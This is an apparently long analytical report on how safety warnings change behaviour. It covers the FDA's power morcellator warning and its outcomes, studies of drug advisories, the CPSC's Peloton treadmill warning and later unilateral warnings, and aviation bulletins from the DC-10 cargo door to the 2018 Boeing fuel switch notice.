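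The risk of hidden sarcoma depends so much on age that a single figure was probably the wrong way to express it. *Safety Warning about Laparoscopic Power Morcellation in Hysterectomy* (Xu, Desai and colleagues, 2022) used estimates from a later study of women who had their uterus removed for apparently harmless conditions. The rate was 0.04% at ages 35 to 39 (1 in 2,500), 0.14% at 45 to 49 (about 1 in 700) and 0.55% at 55 to 59 (about 1 in 180). The FDA's figure was therefore too low for some women and far too high for others. The November guidance partly reflected this, since it singled out women around or past menopause as a group who should not have the procedure.

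### What surgeons did

Some hospitals made the FDA's advice binding on their surgeons. Brigham and Women's and Massachusetts General, both in Boston, banned power morcellation in these operations shortly after the April communication, according to The Hospitalist's *FDA, hospitals caution against laparoscopic power morcellation during hysterectomy and myomectomy*. Insurers also restricted the procedure. In a survey that *Recent advances in benign gynecological laparoscopic surgery* describes, 61% of gynaecological surgeons said they had stopped using the device immediately after the FDA's announcement.

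Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Trends in use and outcomes of women undergoing hysterectomy*, measured the change in power morcellator use in the records of more than 500 US hospitals. According to MDedge, a medical news site, surgeons used the devices in 13.7% of minimally invasive hysterectomies in the last quarter of 2013 and in 2.8% by the first quarter of 2015, a fall of about 80%.

The FDA's warning does not explain all of the decline in use. Use peaked in the quarter when the Wall Street Journal published its story, so surgeons had read about the danger months before any official warning. The biggest manufacturer had also withdrawn its product by the end of the period. Fear of lawsuits also played a part. In an Italian survey cited in *Contained Morcellation*, 58.7% of gynaecologists said they would change their practice after the FDA's communication only to avoid litigation.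 Although the FDA has no authority in Italy, a patient's lawyer there could still quote its warning.

However, Ethicon kept selling morcellators through more than four months of bad publicity, then stopped less than two weeks after the FDA issued its safety communication. In its letter, Ethicon cited the communication as a reason. The warning therefore most clearly affected the manufacturer and, through it, every hospital that might have bought a new device.

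### Whether the switch hurt patients

Surgeons who stopped using the morcellator could open the abdomen instead, which means a longer recovery and more complications. Several research groups studied whether this switch harmed patients.

*Practice patterns and postoperative complications* (Harris, Swenson and colleagues, 2015) compared hysterectomies in Michigan in the 15 months before the April communication with those in the eight months after it. *Practice patterns and complications of benign hysterectomy following the FDA statement* (Multinu, Casarin and colleagues, 2018) used records from 603 hospitals and looked separately at women with fibroids.

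| Study | Women | Open surgery | Complications |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wright and colleagues | 203,520 | 27.1% to 31.8% | No change |
| Harris and colleagues | about 15,400 | Up 1.7 points (not significant) | Major, excluding blood transfusions: 2.2% to 2.8% |
| Multinu and colleagues, fibroids only | 25,571 | 37.2% to 43.0% | Major: 1.9% to 2.4%; minor: 2.7% to 3.3% |
| Multinu and colleagues, all | 75,487 | | No change |

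These results conflict less than they seem to. Surgeons mostly used morcellators on women with large fibroids or those keeping their cervix, so any harm from using them less should show up most clearly among fibroid patients. Multinu and colleagues found it there, with major complications rising from 1.9% to 2.4%, or one extra for every 200 women. The Michigan evidence is weaker. The increase in major complications was no longer statistically significant when Harris and colleagues included blood transfusions, and the rate of repeat operations didn't change, though more patients returned to hospital within 30 days (4.2%, up from 3.4%).

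The warning was meant to keep surgeons from spreading cancer, but none of these studies counted the cases it prevented. Xu and colleagues tried to weigh the warning's benefits and harms in one calculation. They used records from 12 states for the year starting in October 2014 and estimated how surgeons would have treated the same patients if they had kept to their 2013 practices.

Open surgery made up 27.1% of hysterectomies instead of an expected 24.0%. The bigger change was between two kinds of keyhole surgery, as many surgeons followed the advice without opening the abdomen. Operations that leave the cervix in place, which usually need a morcellator, fell from an expected 14.0% to 6.1%. Those that also remove the cervix rose from 46.5% to 51.5%, because the surgeon can often take the uterus out through the vagina.

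In an estimate scaled up to 353,567 women nationally, the changes led to 1,219 extra major complications, 314 extra minor ones and four extra deaths. The changes also prevented surgeons from cutting up an estimated 412 hidden cancers, 86 of them sarcomas. Xu and colleagues combined these outcomes into quality-adjusted life years, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. The country gained an estimated 867 quality-adjusted life years, or slightly less than one day per patient, at a cost of $19.5 million.

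That benefit is small and uncertain. The researchers ran the model 1,000 times with different plausible inputs, and the change was cost-effective at the conventional threshold of $50,000 per year of healthy life in only 54% of the runs. They also assumed that no surgeon used an uncontained morcellator after the warning, although Wright and colleagues found that some power morcellation continued in early 2015. If keyhole surgery would have kept growing without the warning, using 2013 as the baseline understates the number of extra complications.

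The warning's harmful effects seem to have faded as surgeons adapted. Xu and colleagues cite a study which found that by the end of 2016 keyhole hysterectomy had returned to the level expected without the warning. BIDMC's *Study Reports on Trends in Hysterectomy after FDA Warnings about Power Morcellator* (2019) describes research on nearly 180,000 operations that found a similar pattern, with a temporary return to open surgery. The FDA also revised its advice, and since February 2020 it has recommended power morcellation only for suitable patients and only inside a containment bag (FDA (2020)). When it allowed the first such bag in 2016, it required the manufacturer to warn buyers that the bag had not been clinically shown to reduce the risk of spreading cancer.

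### How to measure an ordinary warning

An 80% fall in use is far from typical. To measure the usual effect of a warning, researchers need a method that also works for little-known warnings, and most use an interrupted time series.

Morrow and colleagues used this method, an interrupted time series, by extending the trend line from before each warning and comparing it with later prescriptions. Suppose that doctors write 1,000 prescriptions for a drug in the first month and 10 fewer each month after that. Over the first 24 months the average is 885. If the regulator issues a warning in month 25 and everyone ignores it, the average for the 11 months after that will be 700. Comparing the two averages would suggest that the warning cut prescriptions by 21%. The extended line also predicts 700, so the interrupted time series correctly shows no effect.

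The projected trend can still be misleading if something else changed in the same month, such as a cheaper rival coming on the market, which is why Morrow and colleagues also used comparison groups. The hospital comparisons by Harris and Multinu used neither, so their results are more open to doubt.

Morrow and colleagues screened 128 drug advisories and kept 24, which regulators in Canada, Denmark, the UK and the US had issued between 2009 and 2015. Australia served only as a comparison country. They found an average fall of 5.83% in prescriptions, but results varied widely between advisories. Of the 20 advisories without advice on dosage, five led to a fall of more than 10% and another three to a fall of between 5% and 10%. For the other twelve, the fall was smaller or prescriptions rose. Before adjustment for the comparison group, results ranged from a 29.2% fall after the US warning about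 pioglitazone and bladder cancer to a 5.5% rise after one about sexual side effects of methylphenidate, a drug for attention disorders.

The average would probably have been higher if the study had included famous cases. It left out drugs used mainly in hospitals, and its rule against overlapping interventions would have excluded a warning like the one on morcellators, which came in the same year as a recall, a press campaign and a second official warning. The 6% figure is best read as the effect of a warning accompanied by few or no other interventions.

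### Which warnings doctors follow

*Impact of medicines regulatory risk communications in the UK on prescribing* (Weatherburn, Guthrie and colleagues, 2020) reviewed published studies of British warnings and found much larger effects. Prescribing moved by 34% in the intended direction when the regulator recommended a change in practice because it had changed or restricted a drug's approved uses, compared with a change of 11% when it only asked doctors to be aware of a risk.

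Morrow and colleagues give two reasons why their results differ from these. Many of the studies in the British review covered only four drug classes, compared with 19 in their own study, and included some major restrictions. Researchers may also be more likely to study and publish dramatic cases. Both reasons are plausible, and together they suggest that 34% is too high for an average warning.

The difference between advisories that tell doctors what to do and those that tell them to be careful is harder to dismiss. In Morrow's data, the five advisories with explicit advice that applied to most patients led to an average fall in prescriptions of 11.13%, compared with 4.04% for the rest. With so few advisories, the difference could be chance (p = 0.12), and the researchers chose the comparison after seeing the main results, but it is in the same direction as the British finding. Only one advisory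 in Morrow's sample sharply restricted a drug's approved uses. Prescriptions for that drug, the antifungal ketoconazole, fell by 26.2% before adjustment, the second-largest drop in the study.

A newer study from South Korea suggests that it also matters when the doctor sees the warning. *Impact of Regulatory Post-Market Safety Advisories on Prescribing Practices* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared four warnings that Korean officials sent by letter with eight that appeared as an on-screen alarm while someone was prescribing or dispensing the drug. Some alarms were warnings not to give the drug to a particular group of patients, and others were warnings to take care when giving it to elderly patients.

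| Type of warning | Change in prescriptions (national insurance claims) | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letter | −8.1% | −10.2% to −5.8% |
| Alarm: patient should not have this drug | −92.7% | −95.7% to −87.6% |
| Alarm: take care with this patient | −8.0% | −10.0% to −6.1% |

The alarm asking for care did no better than a letter, so putting a warning on the screen wasn't enough. The very large effect came from combining good timing with a clear "no". That figure needs some caution, because in the national data it comes from a single drug, the painkiller tramadol. In hospital records, Kim reported a smaller fall of 73% for alarms with a clear "no", and no significant change for alarms asking for care. Maass and colleagues assigned warnings to German website owners at random, but nobody did this with the doctors. The warnings to doctors also concerned different drugs, so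 some of the differences may come from the drugs themselves.

*How direct healthcare professional communications are operationalised by general practitioners*, a national survey in Ireland, concludes that alerts in the patient's electronic record could help doctors and pharmacists act on safety letters. It also recommends clarifying whether family doctors or hospitals are responsible for acting on a letter.

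Morrow and colleagues list several other explanations that remain untested, including the severity of the risk, the amount of media coverage and the availability of another treatment. All three would have favoured a change in practice in the morcellator case. The danger was a deadly cancer, newspapers covered it for months, and surgeons already knew other ways to do the operation.

### Side effects of a warning

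Doctors sometimes react to a warning in ways the regulator didn't intend. Alharbi, Berrou and colleagues (2023), in *Factors influencing the implementation of medicine risk communications by healthcare professionals*, mention doctors who stop treatment unnecessarily or apply a restriction to patients it wasn't meant for. Similarly, the FDA's worry about morcellators was mainly for women with fibroids, but according to Xu and colleagues, surgeons changed how they did hysterectomies for all kinds of benign conditions.

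Safety advice can have unintended effects even when doctors follow it. In January 2013 the FDA warned about the sleeping pill zolpidem and gave advice on dosage. Morrow and colleagues found that doctors switched to weaker pills but prescribed more of them. The total amount pharmacies dispensed, measured in standard daily doses, ended up 17.8% higher than expected, though a regulator that checked only the strength of the pills would have counted the warning as a success.

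The most disputed warnings are those about antidepressants for young people. In trials, children and teenagers on the drugs had more suicidal thoughts and behaviour than those on a placebo, although none killed themselves. In 2003 British regulators advised against giving most of the newer antidepressants to under-18s, and in 2004 the FDA told manufacturers to add a boxed warning. Prescriptions for young people then fell. Critics argue that the warnings frightened doctors and parents away from treating depression, and that more young people harmed themselves as a result.

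Much of their evidence comes from interrupted time series, and the disagreement is largely about what to count. Suicides among the young are rare, so the yearly figures vary widely. Some researchers have instead counted poisonings with psychiatric drugs, but these include accidents and leave out most other methods of self-harm. A comparison group is also hard to find, because adults and their doctors saw the same headlines. The fall in prescriptions is well established, but the claim that it led to more suicidal acts is much less certain. The dispute shows that a regulator learns little about patients' health from prescriptions alone. Morrow and colleagues didn't measure patients' health, which they name as a priority for future research.

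### Warning before the review is finished

The FDA has recently tried to get warnings out sooner. When a company recalls a medical device, the agency usually assesses the danger and classifies the recall before announcing it. Under a pilot programme that began on 21 November 2024, it instead published an "early alert" when a recall looked likely to be high-risk. The pilot at first covered cardiovascular, gastrorenal, general hospital, obstetric and gynaecological, and urological devices (Gonzalez and Walsh, *How Early is Too Early?*, 2025). On 29 September 2025 the FDA called the pilot a success and extended it to all medical devices.

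The FDA can issue an early alert before it has finished evaluating a problem or even decided whether it warrants a recall, according to ECRI's *FDA expanded its early alert pilot communication program for medical devices*. OR Manager, a trade publication for operating-room staff, reports that the agency issued 17 alerts during the pilot. Alerts can appear within days of a manufacturer notifying its customers, whereas the public might previously have waited months for a formal classification. It is unclear whether hospitals stop using a dangerous device any sooner as a result, since many will already have received the manufacturer's letter. Patients are the most likely to benefit because they don't receive that letter.

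Faster alerts are also more likely to be wrong. If a hospital stops using a device because of an early alert and the danger turns out to be small, its patients may get a worse treatment unnecessarily. The FDA could reduce this risk by stating what it doesn't yet know and correcting alerts quickly, though Weatherburn's results suggest that a tentative warning will also have less effect on what doctors do.

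Early alerts probably wouldn't have helped much with morcellators, because the devices worked as their makers intended and no company was recalling them when the FDA first heard that they could spread cancer. The agency then took about five months to publish its warning. Morcellators had been on sale for 22 years before the FDA received a report of this problem, even though the law requires hospitals to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. In December 2015 the FDA began inspecting hospitals, including five where it knew that morcellators had spread cancer, and found significant breaches of the reporting rules at all five. The GAO noted that hospital staff often didn't know the rules existed or had no training in them.

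## Consumer products: the Peloton treadmill warning of 2021

Manufacturers can be as slow as hospitals to report injuries. US law requires a company to tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) immediately if it learns that a product may be dangerously defective. In December 2018 the exercise company Peloton began receiving reports that its Tread+ treadmill was pulling people and objects underneath it, but it kept selling the machine until April 2021. That month the CPSC told owners with small children to stop using it. Peloton objected, but agreed to a recall 18 days after the warning.

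### From the first reports to the recall

Peloton's Tread+ treadmill had a slatted belt and cost about $4,295. In February 2021 a six-year-old died after being pulled under the rear of the machine, according to American Spa's *Peloton Recalls Its Tread+ and Tread Treadmills*. Peloton made the death public in March, and CPSC announced an investigation. According to Consumer Reports' *Urgent Safety Warning Issued for Peloton Tread+ Treadmill*, the agency urged Peloton to recall the treadmill, but Peloton refused.

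On Saturday 17 April, CPSC published a warning without Peloton's agreement. It knew of 39 incidents, including the death, and urged people with small children or pets at home to stop using the treadmill immediately. It advised anyone who had to keep using the machine to do so in a locked room. CPSC believed at least one incident had happened while a parent was running, so locking the machine between workouts would not be enough. It also posted a graphic video of a child being pulled under a treadmill.

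The law requires CPSC to include the company's comments in the warning. A parent who opened it would therefore also have read Peloton's claims that the warning was "inaccurate and misleading" and that the Tread+ was safe for people who followed the instructions.

Four days later Consumer Reports removed the Tread+ from its ratings. Members of Congress and consumer groups were calling for a recall, according to the Consumer Federation of America. On 5 May Peloton agreed to a recall and said it had been wrong to fight CPSC's request, as Motherly's *Peloton agrees to recall treadmills tied to a child's death* reported. The recall covered about 125,000 machines, according to CPSC's *Peloton Recalls Tread+ Treadmills After One Child Died* (2021). By then Peloton had received 72 reports besides the death, including 29 of injuries to children, some with broken bones.

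The warning probably brought the recall forward. News of the child's death had been public for about a month without leading Peloton to recall the treadmill, much as Ethicon kept selling morcellators through months of bad publicity until the FDA issued its advisory. But politicians and consumer groups were also pressing Peloton, and the company may have feared a lawsuit. Some of that pressure was a reaction to the warning, so the warning's separate effect is impossible to measure.

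The 18 days between the warning and the recall were also short compared with the 28 months between the first reports and the warning. In January 2023 Peloton agreed to pay a civil penalty of $19,065,000. According to CPSC's *Peloton Agrees to Pay $19 Million Civil Penalty* (2023), there had been more than 150 reports of the treadmill pulling in people, pets or objects by the time Peloton notified the agency. That is about twice the number in the recall notice, possibly because CPSC counted differently.

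Arnold & Porter's *CPSC's Civil Penalty Settlement with Peloton Has a Big Number* (2023) breaks the penalty into $16.025 million for late reporting, the most the law then allowed, and $3.04 million for distributing treadmills after the recall. The second amount came to $80,000 for each of the 38 machines involved. Although the recall was voluntary, federal law prohibits anyone from selling a product once its maker has agreed to a recall with CPSC. The late-reporting penalty, for a delay of more than two years, was proportionally smaller, at 3% of the roughly $537 million that 125,000 treadmills would have brought in at full price.

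### What CPSC must do before it names a company

Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act restricts what CPSC can say in public about an identifiable product. *Safe At Home in 2025?* (Murray, 2025), a report for the campaign group U.S. PIRG Education Fund, describes the procedure. CPSC must notify the company at least 15 days before disclosing damaging information. In that time, the company can respond or ask a court to block the disclosure. CPSC can shorten the wait by publishing a finding that public health and safety require less notice. It used this exception for Peloton, stating the finding in one sentence of the warning.

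Fifteen days is a short time, and the law does not require the company's consent. Longer delays occur because acting without consent is risky for CPSC. The company may sue. It also holds most of the complaints and test results, and Foley & Lardner's *CPSC Announces "Record-Breaking Week" of Enforcement Actions Against Chinese Manufacturers* notes that CPSC may postpone a warning to verify its contents, which usually requires the company's cooperation. CPSC also normally needs the company to pay for refunds or repairs. When CPSC hopes to negotiate a recall, it therefore has reasons to stay quiet during the talks, which Murray found can last for years.

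The main argument for the rule is that a mistaken warning can destroy a firm that has done nothing wrong. Even an accurate warning can do more damage than officials intend, as the FDA's announcement about Bon Vivant soup did. Since judges are very reluctant to review agency publicity afterwards, advance notice may be the only useful protection a firm gets. It also lets the firm correct errors before the public relies on them. Manufacturers want more protection. According to Product Safety Letter (2026), the National Association of Manufacturers told CPSC in August 2026 that the agency should have a procedure for determining that a hazard exists before it issues a unilateral warning.

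Critics reply that people keep using the product while the company and the agency argue. Five babies died in Fisher-Price's Snuga swings between 2012 and 2022, but Fisher-Price did not recall the more than 2 million swings until October 2024. Samsung's electric ranges had been switching on accidentally since 2013 and caused about 250 fires before Samsung recalled them in August 2024. These cases show how long a recall can take, but they are weak evidence against section 6(b) in particular because, as Murray acknowledges, the public does not know why either recall took so long.

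CPSC's acting chairman, Peter Feldman, denies that the law prevents the agency from warning people. In a January 2026 statement, CPSC (2026) said that it "does not operate under a 'gag rule'" and pointed to its record number of warnings the year before. CPSC issued three such warnings in 2020 and about 119 in 2025 under the same law, so the law cannot have been the only thing limiting its warnings. But many of the recent warnings concerned small overseas sellers, who seldom have lawyers ready to go to court in the United States. CPSC's success in naming them is therefore weak evidence of how freely it could warn people about a large American manufacturer.

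### When the maker refuses or can't be found

A unilateral warning is one that CPSC issues without the company's agreement. In it, CPSC describes what is wrong with the product and usually advises people to stop using it or throw it away. The warning cannot provide a refund, repair or replacement, which is why the Consumer Federation of America's *The Growing Challenge of E-Commerce and Product Safety* (2025) calls such warnings "no substitute for formal recalls".

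CPSC can also try to force a recall through its own administrative process or in federal court, but the cases take so long that it rarely does. In 2022 it sued Leachco over infant loungers after two babies had died, in 2015 and 2018, and the case was still in court in March 2025. The agency has no authority to make foreign manufacturers and sellers act, according to Consumer Federation of America's *CFA Analysis of 2024 CPSC Safety Warnings* (2025).

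This gives CPSC a reason to pursue the online marketplace, which may be the only company in the chain that the agency can reach. In 2021 CPSC sued Amazon over products including 24,000 carbon monoxide detectors that failed to sound an alarm and nearly 400,000 hair dryers without protection against electrocution. Amazon argued that it only provided logistics for other sellers. CPSC decided in 2024 that Amazon was legally a distributor, and in January 2025 it voted to make the company notify buyers and offer them a refund or other incentive to return or destroy the products. The decision was soon on hold, and in March, nearly four years after the agency began its case, Amazon sued CPSC.

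Asking a marketplace to delete a listing is much faster. CPSC says it sent more than 88,250 takedown notices in 2025, about 50% more than in 2024, for recalled products and products that broke safety rules. The number of notices is a poor measure of how many dangerous products disappeared, because sellers can relist the same item under another name. In October 2024 CPSC warned that a cordless drill could explode. Amazon removed it, but six months later the shopping platform Temu still listed a nearly identical drill with the same branding from a different seller, according to the Consumer Federation of America (2025).

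Platforms can change their behaviour, however. In 2023 CPSC asked for four recalls of powerful magnets sold only on Temu, and neither Temu nor the manufacturers cooperated. In 2024 there were eight recalls of products sold only on Temu and no unilateral warnings about products sold there. When Murray asked whether Temu had become more cooperative, Feldman replied that CPSC intended to "remain quite active in this space" and that its operating plan made Temu a top enforcement priority. The threat of enforcement may have influenced Temu more than the warnings about the magnets did.

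### Why CPSC now warns so often

Unilateral warnings were very rare before 2021. Murray gives the counts for 2018 to 2020 and for 2023 and 2024. She also says that there were more warnings in 2024 than in the previous nine years combined, so there can have been at most 20 in 2021 and 2022 together. The 2025 figure comes from *An Analysis of Consumer Product Recalls in 2025*, in which Mays (2026) counted 422 recalls and calculated that there would have been 541 if every company named in a warning had cooperated.

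| Year | Unilateral warnings |
| --- | --- |
| 2018 | 0 |
| 2019 | 1 |
| 2020 | 3 |
| 2021 and 2022 | At most 20 in total |
| 2023 | 38 |
| 2024 | 63 |
| 2025 | About 119 |

CPSC continued to issue warnings in 2026. On 5 March alone, it told people to stop using certain dressers, snorkel masks and flameless candles, according to Product Safety Letter. Amazon customers had bought about 84,000 of the masks, and the seller had not responded to the agency. Greene, Marquez and Ward (2026) report in *Second Up to Bat at ICPHSO — and Swinging Hard* that CPSC's operating plan for the 2026 fiscal year commits it to keep issuing warnings when companies fail to act.

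Feldman told Murray that the reason for the increase was, "in a word, China", because manufacturers there often can't be found or won't cooperate. Chinese companies were responsible for 42 of the 63 products in the 2024 warnings, and 59 were sold only online. Cheap imports have grown. The Consumer Federation of America says that shipments small enough to enter the country with minimal inspection rose from 153 million in 2015 to more than a billion in 2023.

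CPSC also changed its policy. Imports alone don't explain the timing, because shipments were already growing in 2018, when the agency issued no unilateral warnings. Alexander Hoehn-Saric, who joined the commission in 2021, told Murray that CPSC had wanted to avoid a situation "where the agency knew and the public didn't". Feldman, a commissioner since 2018, had pushed for more warnings for years, partly because they helped CPSC negotiate stronger recalls.

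The products may also have become easier to judge without the maker's help. Among products recalled in 2024, 64% of those sold only online broke a measurable safety standard, compared with 30% of the others. An inspector can buy a bicycle helmet and test it against the standard without seeing the company's files. Peloton said its treadmill met the industry's standards, and deciding whether such a product is still too dangerous takes more evidence and leaves more room for dispute. A quick warning in such a case carries a greater risk of error, as do the FDA's early alerts about medical devices.

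### Getting the maker to agree

Unilateral warnings often attract bad press and calls for a recall, and companies often then agree to one, according to JD Supra's *CPSC Warns Consumers to Stop Using Sport Nets*. Peloton agreed 18 days after the warning about its treadmill. The Chinese maker of HTRC battery chargers, which had ignored CPSC's requests, agreed to recall 34,600 chargers five months after a July 2024 warning. Two recalls of Chinese-made faucets also followed a warning, according to Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Issues Weekly Record Level of Product Safety Notices*.

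Some other companies never agree to a recall. In 2024, CPSC warned about five brands of infant lounger that it believed came from the same Chinese manufacturer, after five babies had died in loungers from three of the brands. The manufacturer refused a recall. Two of the sellers on Amazon issued notices, but only one offered refunds.

These cases fit Gellhorn's view that publicity works best on firms that depend on their good name. Peloton sold an expensive machine under its own brand, through its own showrooms and website, and could not simply start again under another name the way a seller with an interchangeable product and an invented brand can. CPSC now warns most often about sellers of that kind, and they are probably the least likely to respond as Peloton did.

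### Getting owners to act

A recall agreement doesn't remove the product from anyone's home. Owners must hear about it, check whether they have the affected model and then go to the trouble of returning or repairing it. CPSC's announcements usually state how many products a recall covers, but not how many owners later respond. Most of the evidence comes from accidents that happened after a recall:

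| Product | Recall | Reports after the recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electrolux ranges | About 200,000 in 2009 | 212 complaints in 15 years, including 14 fires and 8 burns |
| Honda mowers and pressure-washer engines | 391,800 in 2023 | 2,966 complaints in about eight months, including 38 minor injuries |
| Black+Decker steamers | 518,500 in 2022 | 317 complaints in about 18 months, including 82 burns |
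| Essential Medical Supply bed rails | About 272,000 in 2021 | Two deaths |

The figures Murray collected show that some owners kept using recalled products, but they can't be turned into a response rate. They leave out owners who ignored a recall but had no accident. Also, not every complaint came from someone who missed or ignored the notice. In the Black+Decker case, 94 of the 317 complaints concerned steamers that the company had already repaired or redesigned, so the remedy had failed. Honda received more complaints after its recall than before, perhaps because the announcement prompted people to report faults they would otherwise have put up with.

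Murray's cases suggest why owners fail to act. Many never hear of the recall, because the manufacturer doesn't know who they are and they don't follow the news or CPSC's weekly emails. Others hear of it but find the offer unattractive. The recalled Electrolux ranges had cost at least $1,000, but if one was beyond repair, its owner could get a $50 gift card and up to $60 towards hauling it away after buying another. Essential Medical Supply gave no refund for bed rails bought before November 2015 and told their owners to throw them away. In an earlier review of recalls announced in 2023, U.S. PIRG found that only half of the companies offering refunds had made them reasonably easy to claim. Some required people to ship the product back to get a refund of $2 or $3.

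Owners get even less from a unilateral warning. CPSC advised owners of one brand of substandard bicycle helmet to cut the straps and throw the helmets away, which left them to pay for replacements themselves. A family that can't afford a new helmet may keep the old one even if it believes the warning.

Peloton treadmill owners were in a better position than most. They could claim a full refund until November 2022, and Peloton should have been able to identify most of the original buyers because it sold the treadmill directly. Owners who kept the machine could have Peloton move it for free to a room that children and pets couldn't enter. Peloton also promised a software update that would lock the treadmill after each use and require a four-digit passcode to restart it. The update could reach owners who did nothing, but it wouldn't protect a child who came up behind the machine while a parent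 was running.

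## Aircraft: two bulletins that airlines were free to ignore

Aviation authorities can reach their audience far more easily than CPSC can, because every airliner is on a national register and airlines employ engineers who read safety notices and record each repair. Even so, two aircraft have crashed without having had all the work that a voluntary bulletin recommended. The first crashed near Paris in 1974, killing 346 people, and an unfinished change to its cargo door contributed to the crash. The second, an Air India aircraft that crashed in June 2025, had not had a recommended inspection, but investigators have not found that this played any part.

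### Directives and bulletins

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding rule that requires operators to address an unsafe condition in an aircraft, engine or part. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Pratt & Whitney Turbofan Engines* (2018), for example, required operators of three engine models to replace a valve in certain fuel control units, because engine thrust had risen without any command from the crew during an approach in January 2016 and again during a landing that April. The directive took effect in December 2018, almost three years after the first event.

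Airlines also receive notices that they may legally ignore. A manufacturer's service bulletin explains how to inspect or modify a product. The FAA issues a voluntary notice called the Special Airworthiness Information Bulletin. Transport Canada's *FAA Special Airworthiness Information Bulletins (SAIB)* describes it as "non-regulatory information and guidance" that does not meet the criteria for a directive.

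A service bulletin comes from a company, so it isn't a government advisory. But the FAA can issue a directive that legally requires airlines to follow the bulletin. The directive may leave the technical instructions unchanged.

### The DC-10 cargo door

On 12 June 1972 an American Airlines DC-10 was climbing away from Detroit with 67 people on board when its rear cargo door came off near Windsor, Ontario. Air rushed out of the hold while the cabin above was still pressurised, and part of the cabin floor collapsed. The collapse damaged several of the cables beneath the floor that controlled the tail and one of the engines, but according to the FAA, the crew landed safely by varying engine thrust.

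The door opened outwards, so only its latches held it shut against the pressure inside. The latches were hooks that an electric actuator turned around fixed spools. A ground worker then pulled down a handle on the outside, which slid lock pins into place and closed a small vent door. If the hooks had not turned far enough, the handle was supposed to stick and leave the vent open, which would keep dangerous pressure from building up in the aircraft. But a worker who pulled hard enough could bend a rod in the mechanism and close the vent anyway. The door then looked locked from outside, and the warning light in the cockpit could go out.

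The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US accidents but cannot order repairs, reached much the same conclusion. Its *Aircraft Accident Report* gave the probable cause as latches that had not engaged properly, and described a design that let the door appear closed when it wasn't. The board recommended a lock that nobody could force closed, and a way to protect the floor if the hold suddenly lost pressure.

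The FAA had already drafted an emergency directive on the door. McDonnell Douglas, the maker of the DC-10, proposed instead to issue service bulletins itself, call them mandatory and run a campaign to modify the fleet. The FAA accepted and never made the bulletins binding, so airlines were free to ignore them despite the label. In its later account of the accidents, the FAA called this arrangement unprecedented for such an urgent safety problem.

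McDonnell Douglas had a commercial reason to avoid a directive. It was competing with Boeing and Lockheed to sell wide-body airliners, in a market that many people thought too small for all three. A directive would have drawn potential buyers' attention to the door. It is less clear whether this motive decided the matter. Many airlines made the changes voluntarily and retrained their ground staff.

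### What investigators found on the Turkish aircraft

On 3 March 1974, almost 21 months after the Windsor accident, Turkish Airlines Flight 981 left Paris for London. About ten minutes after take-off, the rear cargo door came off at around 11,000 feet, close to the altitude of the Windsor failure. The floor was carrying a heavier load than at Windsor, and the damage was worse. Six passengers fell out with their seats, and the collapsing floor cut the control cables to the tail. The aircraft crashed in a forest 77 seconds later, killing everyone on board.

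French investigators recovered the door and found that it lacked a support plate called for in one of the manufacturer's bulletins, 52-37. The plate was meant to stop anyone from forcing the handle and vent shut over unlatched hooks. According to the maintenance records, McDonnell Douglas had fitted it. Part of the lock tube had been roughly cut to shape, so someone had started the job and left it unfinished. Nobody noticed when the airline took delivery of the aircraft.

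The investigators also found other faults:

| Part of the door | Correct condition | Condition after the crash |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Support plate | Fitted, as the records stated | Missing |
| Access to the drive mechanism | Modified according to bulletin 52-38 | Modified in a way that did not comply |
| Latch actuator | Extended 297 mm | Extended 277.5 mm, leaving the hooks short of their locked position |
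| Lock pins | Engaged | 1.6 mm short |
| Switch for the cockpit warning light | Keeps the light on until the door locks | Badly adjusted, so the light went out early |

The worker who closed the door reported nothing unusual. French tests on a similar door showed that the vent could close without excessive force when the door was so poorly adjusted. In its account, the FAA suspects that the worker nevertheless pulled harder than the designers had intended, but investigators never established exactly what happened. The door had a window for checking the lock pins, but nobody looked through it before the flight, and its narrow diameter made inspection difficult.

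### Whether a directive would have prevented the crash

The French commission of inquiry thought the FAA was wrong to rely on bulletins instead of a directive in 1972. Without a directive, the changes were optional, and the commission also believed the bulletins had not properly alerted the people concerned to the danger. It recommended using directives whenever safety could be at serious risk, "whatever the financial repercussions".

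The FAA was less certain that a directive would have saved this aircraft. A directive carries the most urgency and reaches the most people, but the aircraft's records already showed that the manufacturer had finished the work. An airline ordered to follow the bulletins could have found the job signed off in those records and truthfully reported that its paperwork was in order.

That objection is strong, but it applies mainly to a directive that airlines could satisfy by checking their records. If the FAA had ordered a physical inspection of every door, a mechanic would have had a good chance of noticing the missing plate. A legal requirement might also have made the factory check its work more carefully before delivery. An order in 1972 would probably have made the crash less likely, though perhaps not by much unless it required a physical inspection.

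The French commission also judged the recommended changes inadequate in themselves, apart from their incomplete installation. The FAA's actions after the crash suggest the same conclusion. On 7 March 1974, four days after the crash, it telegraphed a directive to all DC-10 operators, requiring the changes that the manufacturer had recommended after Windsor. On 22 March it added a requirement for a different locking system. A 1975 directive then required stronger protection against floor collapse on the DC-10, Lockheed L-1011, Boeing 747 and Airbus A300. Making the original bulletins compulsory in 1972 would still have left the floor vulnerable.

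After these orders, a similar hazard remained in other aircraft. The FAA did not review the cargo doors of other airliners until 1989, when a door came off a United Airlines 747 and the loss of pressure pulled nine passengers out over the sea. The following month, the crew of a DC-9 cargo aircraft lost control after a door opened in flight. The NTSB found that Boeing and the FAA had contributed to the United accident by acting slowly after a door opened on a Pan Am 747 in 1987.

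### The fuel switch bulletin of 2018

Pilots of Boeing aircraft use a switch for each engine to supply fuel or cut it off. Each switch has a lock that should prevent accidental movement by requiring the pilot to lift the switch before moving it. Some operators of Boeing 737s found switches that had been installed with the lock disengaged. Someone could move these switches without lifting them, so an accidental knock might shut down an engine in flight.

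The FAA's *Special Airworthiness Information Bulletin*, published on 17 December 2018, warned that many other Boeing models, including the 787, had similar switches. The agency asked owners to test each switch on the ground "at the earliest opportunity" and replace any that moved without being lifted. It also asked owners of certain 737s to fit an improved switch regardless of the test result. The first page carried the notice "Recommendations aren't mandatory."

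In the bulletin, the FAA set no deadline and did not ask for repeat inspections. It asked owners to report faulty locks to Boeing but did not ask them to confirm that they had completed the check, so it had no simple way of finding out how many airlines had followed its advice.

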